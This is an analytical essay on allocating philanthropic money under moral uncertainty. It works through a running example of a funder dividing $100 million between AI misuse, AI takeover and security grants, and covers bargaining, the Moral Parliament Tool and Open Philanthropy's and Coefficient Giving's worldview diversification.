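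Trades over time can take the form of loans. If misuse is likely to become dangerous before takeover does, the present-generation side could borrow from the longtermists now and repay them later. Between separate organizations, this is risky for the lender, because when repayment is due the borrower may have run out of money or may see a new emergency as more important than its promise. A single foundation can enforce the loan, but its credences may have changed by then.

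The two sides could also bet on facts, such as the size of the future. Setting aside security work, suppose the future is equally likely to be large, in which case $100 million of takeover work saves 99 billion lives, or small, in which case it saves 1 billion. The average is still 50 billion. The longtermists could offer the present-generation side the whole budget if the future is small, in return for three-quarters of it if the future is large. The present-generation side's expected share would rise from 60% to 62.5%. Ignoring the few future lives that misuse work saves, the expected number of lives saved by the longtermists' share would rise from 20 billion to about 37 billion.

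Both sides should accept. But if the funder then discovers that the future is small, takeover work gets nothing, even though the funder has a credence of 0.4 in longtermism and a billion lives are at stake. The researcher Wei Dai has raised a similar puzzle about astronomical stakes, and in the 2019 discussion *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?* called it a central open problem for the parliamentary model.

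Lloyd answers that when new evidence arrives, the funder should follow the contract the agents would have signed had they known it all along, so that no one is bound by a deal made in ignorance. In the example, the split returns to 60–40. But if the funder rewrites every bet once the facts are known, no bet takes effect, and neither side can use one to gain influence where it matters most. Lloyd's answer therefore gives up some of the mutual gains that made a market attractive.

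### Should the stakes count?

Kaczmarek and colleagues count it as an advantage of bargaining that a view gets no extra influence from assigning enormous value to an outcome. In one of their cases, you are almost certain that you should save a child from malaria, but a religion you consider almost certainly false implies that saving a soul is astronomically more valuable. MEC may favor funding missionaries, but bargaining doesn't, because your tiny credence in the religion gives its representative very little to bargain with. In the Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing*, Michael Plant similarly argues that MEC pushes us towards a fanatical form of longtermism, while bargaining would justify dividing resources among worldviews.

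Bargaining is still somewhat vulnerable to fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that if talks breaking down would be enormously bad for one view's representatives but only slightly bad for another's, the view with less to lose can win even at a very low credence. But if each view starts with a share of the money equal to its credence, a view with a credence of 1% can never take more than 1% of the money against the others' wishes.

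The problem with ignoring stakes is that the split stays the same even when they shrink. If we divide every figure for future lives in the example by a million and leave out security work, takeover work saves 40,000 present and 50,000 future lives, while misuse work saves 80,000 present and 1,000 future lives. Longtermists still prefer takeover work, but only by 90,000 lives to 81,000. The present-generation side prefers misuse work by 40,000 lives. Starting from credence shares still gives a split of $60 million to $40 million, as it did when the longtermists had 49 billion lives at stake. If the number of lives at stake should affect the split, one of those two splits must be wrong.

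As with normalization, a funder whose two views share a scale can compare the stakes, so ignoring them seems to be an error here. Doubts about a figure as speculative as 50 billion future lives are factual and should lower the estimate itself. Ignoring stakes is a poor safeguard against a mistaken estimate because it gives the same answer at 50 billion lives as at 50,000.

Stakes do count in a more limited way, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe as comparing a choice with others that matter on the same view. Lloyd told a reader who wanted the split to reflect stakes that the property rights approach gives each view more influence over the decisions most important to it. In a foundation with programmes in health, education and AI, the longtermists could therefore give up their say over health and education in exchange for running most of the AI programme. A foundation that works only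 on AI risk has much less to exchange.

### The price of agreement on takeover

With security work available, longtermists can do well without paying anything from outside the budget. They have so much to gain that they might hope to buy control of the whole $100 million cheaply, but they don't need to. The deal that gives $75 million to security work and $25 million to takeover work saves 64,000 present lives, the same number as spending by credence without trade, and about 42.7 billion future lives, more than twice as many. The present-generation side would want slightly more than 64,000 present lives saved, but any increase would make it better off than it would be without trade.

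Without security work, the longtermists need something else to offer. Moving the other side's $60 million from misuse to takeover work would save 0.6 × 40,000 = 24,000 fewer present lives. Suppose the longtermists control money elsewhere and offer to make up the loss with malaria nets at $4,000 a life. They would have to spend $96 million to gain 29.4 billion future lives. Spending that $96 million on takeover work would save 48 billion, so they should make the offer only if the money can't go to takeover work. The vast stakes make them willing to pay a great deal, but the price depends only on what the present-generation side gives up.

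Moving the $60 million loses fewer present lives as the expected death toll of a takeover rises. If a funder expects a takeover to kill about 99% of humanity instead of half, takeover work saves roughly 79,000 present lives. The move then loses only 600 present lives, which $2.4 million of malaria nets would offset.

If everyone would die, neither view loses anything by agreeing. Oddly, Kaczmarek and colleagues would not require agreement even then. When one agent is indifferent, they allow the funder to give the other agent's cause either everything or only that agent's share. They defend this for a man deciding whether to spend his savings on a car or on saving a child, where it keeps morality from demanding too much. But a foundation that stopped at $40 million for takeover work would pass up 29.4 billion future lives for no benefit on either view. That violates a principle they adopt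 from Nash, that a bargain should leave no such gains unclaimed.

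## Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool

So far, the funder has had two moral views and three grants to consider. In 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that helps donors compare causes, released a web tool for larger cases. Users pick the moral views they find plausible, give each view delegates in proportion to their credence in it, and choose from 19 projects. They also choose one of eight aggregation methods, which are rules for turning the delegates' views into a division of the money. Users can therefore keep the moral views fixed and see how much the division depends on the method.

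### From moral views to numbers

Each delegate holds a worldview. The word often covers moral commitments, attitudes to risk and beliefs about the facts, but the tool attaches factual beliefs to the projects instead. A worldview consists of settings for five components, most of them weights between 0 (no importance) and 1 (full importance):

- *Beneficiaries*: how much humans and various kinds of animals matter.
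- *Population*: how much it matters whether someone is alive now, will exist soon or will exist in the further future.
- *Effect type*: how much creating good things matters compared with preventing bad ones.
- *Value type*: how much pleasure and pain, flourishing, and justice and equity count.
- *Risk*: how far to avoid bad outcomes and long shots.

The tool's Kantian, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to other animals. She cares about justice and equity but not about pleasure and pain, considers harm much worse than missed benefits, and is very averse to risk.

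The projects are invented. Each has a scale, which is roughly how much good it would do if it succeeded and one fully valued all its effects. Each also has a breakdown of who and what benefits, such as 90% humans and 10% birds and mammals, and a risk profile, which gives the chances that the project achieves nothing, does far better than expected or backfires. A safety project backfires if it raises the risk it is meant to reduce.

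Leaving risk aside, the tool scores a project under a worldview by taking the project's scale and multiplying it, for each component, by the fraction of the benefits that the worldview values. The funder's takeover work saves 40,000 present lives and 50 billion future ones, so its scale is about 50 billion, and people alive now receive 0.00008% of the benefit. A worldview that counts everyone equally gives the work 50 billion points, while one that counts only people alive now gives it 50 billion × 0.0000008 = 40,000.

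In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues keep moral and factual judgements separate because people's opinions about a particular project mix their values with guesses about what works, and those guesses may be wrong. In their healthcare version, participants supply the values and experts supply the facts.

### Three ways of voting

Four of the tool's eight methods appeared in earlier sections: My Favourite Theory, MEC, Nash bargaining and the Moral Marketplace. The tool's Moral Marketplace is simpler than Kaczmarek and colleagues' theory of that name, because it divides the budget among the worldviews and allocates each share according to that worldview alone, without bargaining. A fifth method, maximin, picks the allocation that is best for the least satisfied worldview. It would give the funder's $100 million to security work, which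 scores 0.8 on both views. The other three methods are voting rules.

In approval voting, delegates approve every allocation whose score meets a threshold, and the one with the most approvals wins. Suppose the funder's parliament of 60 present-generation delegates and 40 longtermists has to give the $100 million to a single grant. If delegates approve anything with a rescaled score of at least 0.8, all 100 approve security work and it wins. If the threshold is 0.81, each side approves only its favourite, and misuse work wins by 60 votes to 40.

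The usual form of ranked-choice voting starts by counting first choices. If no project has a majority, the project with the fewest first choices drops out, and its votes pass to the next choice on each ballot. Misuse work wins immediately with 60 first choices. Security work has none, although it is everyone's second choice. In the tool, delegates using this rule vote on projects rather than on ways to divide the money, so one project always gets all of it.

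The Borda rule gives each option one point for every option ranked below it. MacAskill and colleagues suggest using it for views that only rank options. The suggestion comes from a 2016 paper in which MacAskill treats moral uncertainty as a voting problem. Under this rule, misuse work again wins among the funder's three grants. But suppose someone adds a weaker takeover grant that saves 30,000 present and 30 billion future lives. Present-generation delegates rank it last, and longtermists rank it above only misuse work.

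| Grant | Borda points, three grants | Borda points, four grants |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse work | 120 | 180 |
| Security work | 100 | 200 |
| Takeover work | 80 | 180 |
| Weaker takeover grant | – | 40 |

Security work now wins, though both sides prefer it to the added grant and nobody has changed their mind about the other three. Longtermists rank the new grant between security work and misuse work, and Borda treats the wider gap between those two as if it measured strength of preference.

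### Raising the stakes

Rethink Priorities used an imaginary project, the Cassandra Fund, to test how much a project's scale matters. The fund raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. Its scale depends on how long and how happy the future would be, and on whether the fund should get all the credit for a future that others helped to protect. By default, its scale is more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project and more than ten times that of a shrimp welfare project. Even so, the fund doesn't rank first under any worldview. In a parliament with equal seats for every worldview, it does badly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting.

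When Rethink Priorities made the scale ten times larger, many more worldviews strongly favoured the fund. The fund then did well under MEC and Nash bargaining, but it still did not do well under approval voting.

Rethink Priorities notes that even a future worth orders of magnitude more does not change how person-affecting consequentialism, the tool's version of the present-generation view, rates work on existential risk. That is right in principle, but users have to enter the numbers carefully. Suppose the funder raises the scale of takeover work from 50 billion to 500 billion because the future looks larger, but forgets to reduce the share of the benefit that goes to people alive now. The present-generation score then rises from 40,000 to 400,000, and takeover work seems to score higher than misuse work on both views.

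MEC necessarily responds to scale. Nash bargaining also responds when the scale of one project changes, because this alters how the project compares with the others on the same view. Multiplying all of a view's numbers by the same factor leaves the bargain unchanged. If takeover work saved 500 billion future lives and the other grants saved as many as before, security work's longtermist score would fall from 0.8 to about 0.08. Security work would no longer be an attractive compromise, and the bargain would change from $100 million for security work to $60 million for misuse work and $40 million for takeover work.

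Under approval voting with a threshold of 0.8, takeover work would gain no votes from the same change. The 40 longtermists would withdraw their approval from security work, but takeover work would still have only their 40 votes. The present-generation delegates don't count the larger future, so their scores would stay the same, and misuse work and security work would have 60 votes each.

Assumptions about risk also affect the rankings. If the Cassandra Fund had no downsides and a 10% chance of success, it would rank first under about half the worldviews, even at a fairly modest scale. Rethink Priorities concludes that for people with the moral views common in effective altruism, the main factual uncertainties are at least as important as the moral ones.

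### A parliament of effective altruists

Rethink Priorities also used the tool to model the effective altruism movement as a whole. In a 2019 survey of effective altruists, about 67% identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with another form of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics, 3.5% with deontology and 9.5% with other views. A quarter of the utilitarians leaned towards negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters.

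The model therefore gives two-thirds of the seats to utilitarians of various kinds, a quarter of them negative utilitarians. The largest blocs are total utilitarians and total welfare consequentialists, who value present and future individuals equally. Consequentialists who are averse to risk, focus on the short term or count only existing people get fewer seats. The remaining third goes to views further from utilitarianism. Egalitarians hold many of these seats, to represent people who mainly care about how we treat animals.

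The choice between misuse and takeover depends most on the share of delegates who count future people. The survey answers don't show this share, because a utilitarian may or may not count future people. Rethink Priorities had to use its own judgement, and it acknowledges that the survey gives only rough guidance and doesn't show how uncertain each person is.

The delegates considered nine projects. Three were in global health and development (tuberculosis, cash transfers and the just treatment of humans), three in animal welfare (chickens, shrimp and a project called Happier Animals Now) and three in global catastrophic risk (the Cassandra Fund, pandemics and AI).

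| Method | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Strongly towards catastrophic risks |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | All to shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Several areas, with little for standard global health projects |
| Moral Marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest spread, with similar results for both |

Under MEC, the money went to AI and shrimp, because each has very large stakes on some worldviews, and the pandemic project received nothing. Under ranked-choice voting, neither AI nor pandemics received anything. My Favourite Theory favoured catastrophic risks because the most popular worldview gives weight to scale and doesn't discount later benefits. The methods that spread the money divided it between catastrophic risks and the other areas. Rethink Priorities assumed that each project does less good per dollar as it receives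 more, which accounts for some of the spreading, but it found the same general pattern without that assumption.

The bargainers probably ended up close to the Moral Marketplace because most worldviews could find a project that suited them well, so they had little need to trade. A project like the funder's security work, which is nearly as good as each side's favourite, would have given them a reason to trade.

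Pandemic work is only a rough stand-in for work on misuse, so MEC's choice of AI over pandemics does not amount to a choice of takeover over misuse. Much pandemic work also helps against natural outbreaks, which makes it more valuable to people alive now than a project aimed only at engineered pathogens. It does nothing about cyberattacks or other weapons. And some of the best protection against misuse, such as stopping AI models from helping people make pathogens, could equally count as AI work.

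MEC's result also doesn't test whether vast stakes swamp everything else, because the tool's default scales keep out the astronomical numbers that cause swamping. In a set of scores from the tool's page, Rethink Priorities gives the pandemic project 113 points and the tuberculosis project 54 on total welfarist consequentialism, which fully counts future people. Preventing pandemics is therefore only about twice as good as fighting tuberculosis on that worldview. In the running example, by contrast, misuse work saves 40,000 future lives for every life that the same money would save through malaria nets. Rethink Priorities chose the default scales to produce intuitive rankings, which seems reasonable for a teaching tool.

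### What the scores leave out

Rethink Priorities designed the projects to bring out differences between worldviews and warns that they don't accurately describe any real charities they may resemble. Its researchers discussed the settings for many hours and found it hard to agree, since there are many plausible ways to represent the same worldview or project. Donors therefore can't use the tool to work out how much to give to real work on AI or pandemics, though they can see which assumptions the answer depends on.

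The tool handles non-consequentialist theories worst. Rethink Priorities admits that deontologists might care more about which acts are permissible than about how much value they produce, and might behave differently in a parliament, but the tool turns their views into scores anyway. A Kantian who thinks it simply wrong to put everyone under surveillance to stop a few terrorists from making a pathogen can give the project a low score but can't veto it. Oddly, because the tool multiplies the fractions and she gives no weight to pleasure, pain or flourishing, she would also give zero to a project that prevents an engineered plague, unless whoever enters the data counts being murdered as an injustice.

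### Davis on uncertainty about methods

In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, Rethink Priorities' chief executive used the tool to argue against being confident that any cause is best (Davis, July 2025). Davis tried several sets of credences, including equal credence in every worldview and equal credence in only the consequentialist ones. Each run had three projects from each of three cause areas: global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Under the same moral and factual assumptions, at least 75% of the money, and sometimes nearly all of it, could go to any one of these areas, depending on the method.

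Davis added one more project, on reducing the worst pest management practices. With only consequentialist worldviews in the parliament, this substantially changed the Borda result and slightly changed some of the other results. The weaker takeover grant had a similar effect on the funder's Borda vote. Davis picked the extra project to see what would happen, and suspects that other additions would make a bigger difference.

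The exercise compared broad areas, so it didn't test AI against pandemics. But the funder's example gives much the same pattern of results. With credences fixed at 0.6 and 0.4, ranked-choice voting gives everything to misuse work, maximin to security work, and MEC, measured in lives, to takeover work.

Davis thinks the evidence for any of the methods is weak, which makes it hard to work out which one is correct. Philosophers have worked on the problem seriously only since about 2000. They often agree about a method's strengths and weaknesses but not about how much each one matters. For example, one person rejects expected value because it leads to fanaticism, while another accepts fanaticism to keep the theory tidy. Davis considers even a compelling argument for MEC to be weaker evidence than a single randomized trial in social science, and effective altruists already tend to distrust single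 trials.

That comparison seems a little unfair to the philosophers, who have proved some of their results. We know that majority voting can produce cycles and that MEC can follow a view with very little credence. How much we should mind is still an open question, and Davis's doubts about that are justified.

Choosing a method also leaves some details unsettled. A supporter of MEC has to decide how to compare moral views and how to handle extreme values. A supporter of bargaining has to decide whether a view with huge stakes should act like a coalition partner or like a terrorist who refuses any compromise. For approval voting, someone has to set the threshold, and Davis sees no natural place to put it. In the funder's case, changing the threshold from 0.8 to 0.81 shifts $100 million.

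A method can also rest on moral assumptions. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles allowing it. Davis doubts that Scanlon would accept MEC. Scanlon might prefer a rule that protects the least satisfied view, as maximin does. If so, people who disagree about ethics may also disagree about which method to use.

Davis concludes that we shouldn't be confident that any one of preventing catastrophes, helping animals or helping the global poor is the best use of money. This is a reason to diversify, though Davis doesn't argue for that at length. We can still rank some charities, because one that achieves the same thing as another at greater cost is worse. That helps a funder choose between two grants against engineered pathogens, but not between misuse and takeover, where the grants protect different people.

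The tool's team is less pessimistic about choosing a method. When Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues answered readers' questions in August 2024, one of them said the choice depends on what kind of community we want to be and which democratic ideals should guide us, and that we can make progress on this even if other uncertainties persist. This makes sense for a movement whose members have to live with one another's decisions, but it offers less guidance to a single funder, because the funder's delegates are imaginary and have no right to a fair vote.

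In the forum discussion of Davis's article, Lukas Gloor objected that it can be prudent to form firm convictions on contested questions, such as whether creating happy people matters. Gloor thinks that there may be no objective answer and that settling one's values is partly like choosing a career. Davis replied that the evidence for this view of ethics is no stronger than the evidence for its rivals. If Gloor is right, a funder with settled convictions doesn't need an aggregation method, but a foundation whose trustees disagree still does.

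Another reader, Vasco Grilo, gives 100% credence to one form of utilitarianism and so has no other moral views to combine it with. Grilo is still very unsure which projects are best, because the answer depends heavily on what life is like for other animals, including soil nematodes. Similarly, a committed longtermist can be unsure what to prioritize because they don't know whether humanity would recover from an engineered pandemic.

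Davis's article also prompted the *July ’25 EA Newsletter Poll* (2025), which asked whether one can rationally choose between causes without engaging deeply with philosophy. One respondent thought this was possible at least sometimes, because people can see that children dying is bad without deep philosophy, and the goal of having fewer children die is enough to rank some causes. That goal would also rank the funder's grants, but only after someone decides whether to count children who haven't been born yet.

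## Worldview diversification at Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, a large funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has faced the choice of method in its grantmaking. It advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and a growing number of other donors. It directed more than $1 billion in 2025, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It practises worldview diversification, dividing a budget among several plausible worldviews and spending each share by that worldview's standards. Here, unlike in Rethink Priorities' tool, a worldview includes beliefs about the facts and about what counts as good evidence.

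### One worldview or several?

*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016), by a co-founder of the organization, begins with the case against diversifying. At the time, malaria nets saved a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns to free hens from cages achieved the equivalent of a year of hen life for about a cent. If the two kinds of year count equally, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If a human year counts 100 times as much as a hen year, the campaigns still do 100 times as much good, and if hens don't matter, they do none. Only a narrow range of values would make the two causes about equally good, so one of them is probably far better. A charitable funder can also bet everything on its best guess, because failing to do good doesn't bankrupt it.

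Karnofsky's reply applies when a funder finds several worldviews highly plausible and would face strongly diminishing returns in any one of them. He guessed that once spending on a cause such as AI risk reached tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5X good in the best one and X in each of the others. Spreading the money evenly achieves 5X + 9X = 14X, while putting it all into the best worldview achieves 2 × 5X = 10X. The advantage of spreading disappears once the best worldview is nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky accepts that a difference of orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns.

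Longtermists claim that sort of difference. Some say we should focus on the far future even if there is a 99% chance that the arguments for doing so are misguided. Karnofsky, by contrast, tends to think the plausible worldviews have roughly similar expected value once we allow for doubts about how to model expected value. This view is hard to defend with a calculation, and Karnofsky admits that the uncertainty is difficult to model formally.

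Karnofsky also makes an argument that doesn't require comparing worldviews. If people with different values agreed on how to use resources before they knew who would have them, they might decide that anyone who ended up far richer than the others should fund everybody's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns. On Karnofsky's figures, the rich person would achieve about half as much for their own cause as they could have without the agreement, while the others would be far better off.

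In the essay, Karnofsky recommends diversification only for large funders. He doesn't think it makes sense for someone who gives $100,000 a year, or for someone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

### Separate buckets of money

In a 2018 update, Open Philanthropy proposed dividing its capital into buckets that reflected different worldviews. The main ones were longtermism, near-termism that counts only humans, and near-termism that also counts animals. Each bucket would have its own standard for deciding whether to make a grant or save the money, replacing the single benchmark the organization had used before.

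One reason was that it is hard to find a common unit. We can fix the value of a human life and ask what a chicken's life might be worth, or fix the value of a chicken's life and ask what a human's might be worth. If we have substantial credence in both views about animals, the first method sends most of the money to chickens and the second sends most of it to humans. We could apply the same methods to generations. Longtermism dominates if we fix the value of a present life, while the present-generation view dominates if we fix the value of a future life, because on the latter view a present life is worth astronomically more than a future one. Open Philanthropy found the first method more intuitive for animals but saw no clear principle for choosing between the two.

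Another reason was that some near-termists reject longtermism because they distrust speculation about the distant future. A funder that tests this distrust with an expected-value calculation dominated by speculative numbers has already assumed that the distrust is mistaken.

Open Philanthropy also wanted to fund "outlier opportunities", where a funder can do an unusually large amount of good by one worldview's standards while giving up a modest, ordinary amount by another's. Its example was a $1 million medical project that improves two million years of human life. That is about a thousand times better than the usual ways of helping people, and Open Philanthropy saw a strong case for funding it even if hen campaigns scored more than twice as high per dollar. For the same reason, a cheap measure that greatly reduced the risk of an engineered pandemic might deserve funding even from a funder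 that normally prioritized preventing AI takeover.

The size of each bucket would depend partly on credence, meaning how likely staff thought they were to endorse a worldview after long reflection, and partly on how much was at stake under that worldview. A worldview with 20% credence and opportunities 1,000 times as good as its rival's should get more than 20% of the money, though not all of it. Possible deals between worldviews and practical needs, such as building expertise in science and policy, would also count. The funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision. Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least half of all capital for longtermist work and about 10% for "straightforward charity", such as the programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

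"Near-termist" here differs slightly from "present-generation". Open Philanthropy described one version that counts good people could in principle observe within about 50 years, and another that counts future people up to a limit of 10 to 100 times the number alive today. The second version would change the ranking in the running example. Suppose takeover work saves its 40,000 present lives through a 1 in 100,000 chance of stopping a takeover that would kill four billion people. If the limit is ten times today's eight billion, the same chance is worth 800,000 future lives. Misuse work saves 80,000 present lives and, with a fiftieth of the future benefit, 16,000 future ones. The totals are 840,000 lives for takeover work and 96,000 for misuse work, so both the longtermist and the near-termist buckets would fund takeover work.

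### Fairness agreements

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on these questions at Open Philanthropy, described three ways a funder could divide money between worldviews: give everything to the one with the most at stake, split the money by credence, or follow "fairness agreements". Cotra favoured a mixture, with perhaps a quarter of the money allocated by fairness agreements.

The idea is to imagine representatives of the worldviews, each holding an equal share of the money, who negotiate before they know any relevant facts about the world. They would give up money in some situations to get more in situations where it does unusually much good by their own standards. If the greatest threat to humanity turned out to be an asteroid with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone, it would seem unfair for longtermists to keep a third of the money, because they would gladly have traded it for a larger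 share in a more dangerous world. Open Philanthropy suggested a rule of this kind, under which longtermist buckets gain money if the risk of permanent collapse over the next century seems to exceed some level, and near-termist buckets gain money if it seems to fall below another.

It is hard to decide what the representatives expected beforehand. For example, it is unclear whether the very large number of animals on factory farms exceeds what someone should have predicted at the start of the Industrial Revolution. A stranger problem arises if the representatives negotiated before knowing the size of the universe. Longtermists would then trade nearly all their influence in smaller universes for control of the largest possible one. Our universe could have been much larger, so they would have little money left here.

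Cotra was willing to take something from longtermists on this basis, but not everything. Cotra preferred to start from what staff at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy expected when they began this work around 2010. If helping chickens then turned out to be surprisingly easy, chickens should get more. This starting point is at least usable, although there is no deep reason why the expectations of a few charity researchers in 2010 should determine what is fair.

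Advances in AI probably strengthen the longtermist claim to funding. Open Philanthropy argued in 2018 that if it was right about how much AI could transform the world, the present was an unusually good time to influence the long-term future. But more capable AI can increase the risks of both misuse and takeover. A fairness agreement could therefore move money from global health to catastrophic risks without settling whether work on misuse or work on takeover should receive it.

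### What a common scale would change

Coefficient Giving now works with four worldviews. One focuses on global health and wellbeing and generally favours evidence, feedback and measurable gains. The others focus on global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and extending moral concern to animals. Coefficient Giving thinks these worldviews may be incommensurable, meaning that no shared scale can measure them all. It therefore generally allocates money according to how credible or well supported it finds each one. It acknowledges that this position is controversial and that, by any single standard, it will do less good than it could.

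It specifically rejects using the value of saving a life today as a common currency, the scale on which MEC gives all $100 million to takeover work, because worldviews can differ on what kind of thing matters and not just on how much. Someone who prizes reciprocity and social bonds among people alive today has a different idea of value from someone who adds up welfare over millions of years. This is a good reason to doubt that one scale fits all four worldviews, but a weaker one for the funder in the running example, whose two moral views both count lives and give present lives the same value.

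If a common scale existed, the argument from incommensurability would fail, and Coefficient Giving would lose its main reason for allocating by credibility alone. Its other arguments would still hold, but they support a more modest conclusion.

The argument from diminishing returns needs a common scale because it compares the last dollar spent on one worldview with the first dollar spent on another. Coefficient Giving accepts that this argument has less force if one worldview looks overwhelmingly stronger. In the running example, under MEC measured in lives, returns to takeover work would have to fall to about a fiftieth of their initial level before misuse work received anything. Even then, misuse work would be funded almost entirely because of the future lives it saves. Cotra similarly argued that, in the real budget, diminishing returns explain why longtermists fund several causes but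 not why they would fund anything aimed at people alive today, since they could always fund another long shot or save the money for later.

The option value of working in several fields would also remain. Coefficient Giving's views have changed considerably over a decade, and having staff and contacts in several fields lets it move money quickly when its views change again. But this justifies only a small presence in each field, not a share of the budget equal to credence. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that most of the benefit of staffing a cause came from one full-time specialist and the partial attention of one to three colleagues.

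The same applies to organizational resilience. Lessons from global health can improve work on biosecurity, and a varied organization attracts people with different perspectives who notice one another's blind spots. These benefits depend on having several serious programmes, but they do little to help decide whether one programme should get 10% or 40% of the money.

The agreement Karnofsky imagines behind a veil of ignorance doesn't depend on whether a common scale exists, since people with different values could find it fair either way. But a single funder with such a scale would have less reason to treat its own doubts as if they were disagreements between separate people.

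### Where misuse and takeover fall

In the running example, sizing buckets by credence gives $60 million to misuse work and $40 million to takeover work, because each moral view favours different work. Coefficient Giving's worldviews don't produce this split because both risks fall mainly within the catastrophic-risk worldview, just as Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan placed both biosecurity and AI risk in the longtermist part of the budget. Dividing money among worldviews determines the combined budget for the two risks, and the funder needs another way to divide that budget between them.

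If the catastrophic-risk side receives $100 million and judges grants only by their effects on the long-term future, then under the example's figures takeover work gets all of it unless its returns fall fiftyfold. The 60–40 split reappears only if the funder divides this money again, by credence in the two moral views.

A present-generation funder who worries about misuse doesn't clearly fit any of the four worldviews. The global health worldview often focuses on people living in poverty today, but it tends to favour measurable results, and nobody can measure the harm that a prevented pandemic would have done. Someone who wanted clear evidence might choose malaria nets, even though misuse work saves more present lives in the example. Open Philanthropy recognized in 2018 that some work on catastrophic risks might be worth funding for the sake of the current generation alone, but under its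 plan that work would have to compete with very different kinds of charity.

The global health side also funds a small amount of AI work. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving programme that expects to spend $10–30 million on making AI advances improve health and wellbeing, with particular attention to risks and benefits in poorer countries. The catastrophic-risk programmes are far larger, as the figures in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) show.

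| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity | AI dollars per biosecurity dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion | over $150 million so far | – |

The AI figures cover technical safety, security and building the field. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to this work, slightly more than in all of 2025. It also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization, roughly as much as all its biosecurity grants for the year to date.

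Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for moving faster on AI: transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and organizations will need time to prepare for a possible wave of new donations. These reasons explain why the AI budget is growing, but not why it is more than five times the biosecurity budget. Cotra earlier argued for funding both because, although AI was probably the bigger problem, the last dollar spent on it would probably do less good than a dollar spent on biosecurity. This argument is sensible, but it doesn't imply any particular ratio of spending.

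Beliefs about diminishing returns have evidently changed. In 2016 Karnofsky expected that, over the following decade, returns on AI risk spending would diminish strongly above tens of millions of dollars a year. The AI budget is now more than ten times that size, and Coefficient Giving says its impact is limited mainly by staff time. The field has grown and the problem looks more urgent, so Karnofsky's guess may have been reasonable at the time, but it would have been a poor basis for a permanent budget.

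The ratio of AI to biosecurity spending is not the ratio of spending on takeover to spending on misuse. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* describes a fund for guarding against catastrophic biological risks, especially those from advanced technology. Someone could create such a risk without AI, or by accident. The AI budget includes security work, which helps against both misuse and takeover.

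Longtermist stakes have clearly not come to dominate how funding is divided between worldviews. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 through 2028. The $1 billion for 2026 is about as much as the expected commitments to AI safety that year. In 2025, AI safety and biosecurity together received $416 million, less than 42% of everything Coefficient Giving directed. In 2018, Open Philanthropy had expected to put at least half of its capital into longtermist work. The comparison with 2025 is only approximate, because other grants may also serve longtermist purposes.

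### Fixed budgets and missed trades

Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, criticizes a simple version of the method in which each cause gets a fixed amount every year. The best available grants vary from year to year, so the funder values one kind of good against another at different rates in different years. Moving money between the causes could then produce more of both kinds of good.

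Suppose the funder in the running example spends $60 million on misuse work and $40 million on takeover work each year. In the first year, an extra $1 million would save 800 present lives through misuse work or 500 million future lives through takeover work. In the second year, misuse grants are half as effective and takeover grants are twice as effective, so an extra $1 million would save 400 present lives or 1 billion future lives. If the funder keeps the same budgets, it acts as if a present life were worth 625,000 future lives in the first year and 2.5 million in the second.

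If the funder instead moves $10 million from takeover to misuse in the first year and the same amount back the other way in the second, the results are

present lives saved by misuse work: 8,000 − 4,000 = 4,000 more
future lives saved by takeover work: 10 billion − 5 billion = 5 billion more.

Counting each grant's benefits under the other worldview as well makes the gains slightly larger for future lives and doubles them for present ones. Fixed budgets forgo both gains, along with the gain from pooling money for security work.

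Sempere accepts that trade between worldviews could fix this flaw, but argues that the resulting exchange rates would be "dangling", because they would depend on accidents such as which side bargains harder. Sempere would rather have the funder estimate how much it values progress in each area, then equalize the value of the last dollar spent across areas and years. The research this requires is advanced for global health but rudimentary for speculative longtermist work. Sempere thinks better estimates would cost less than $10 million, which is little for a foundation with tens of billions.

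A commenter on *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* points out that the problem comes from fixing annual budgets, not from having several worldviews. A funder with one worldview would waste money in the same way if it spent the same sum every year. The funder could solve most of the problem by saving part of a worldview's budget for later years or borrowing from that worldview's future budget. In the example, it could spend $10 million more on misuse in the first year and $10 million less in the second, and do the reverse for takeover. As long as the funder has reserves to draw on, this produces the same gains without an exchange rate between present and future lives.

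Borrowing from another worldview's budget is riskier. The same commenter imagines people who grow more alarmed about AI every year and keep borrowing from the budget for farm animals, promising to repay it when they become less alarmed, which may never happen. Separate budgets exist partly to protect the other causes in case the worries about AI are badly mistaken. The lender could ask for specific predictions about what would make the borrower more or less alarmed, but working those out would take a lot of effort. This seems a good reason to limit loans, though not to forbid small trades that both sides can check.

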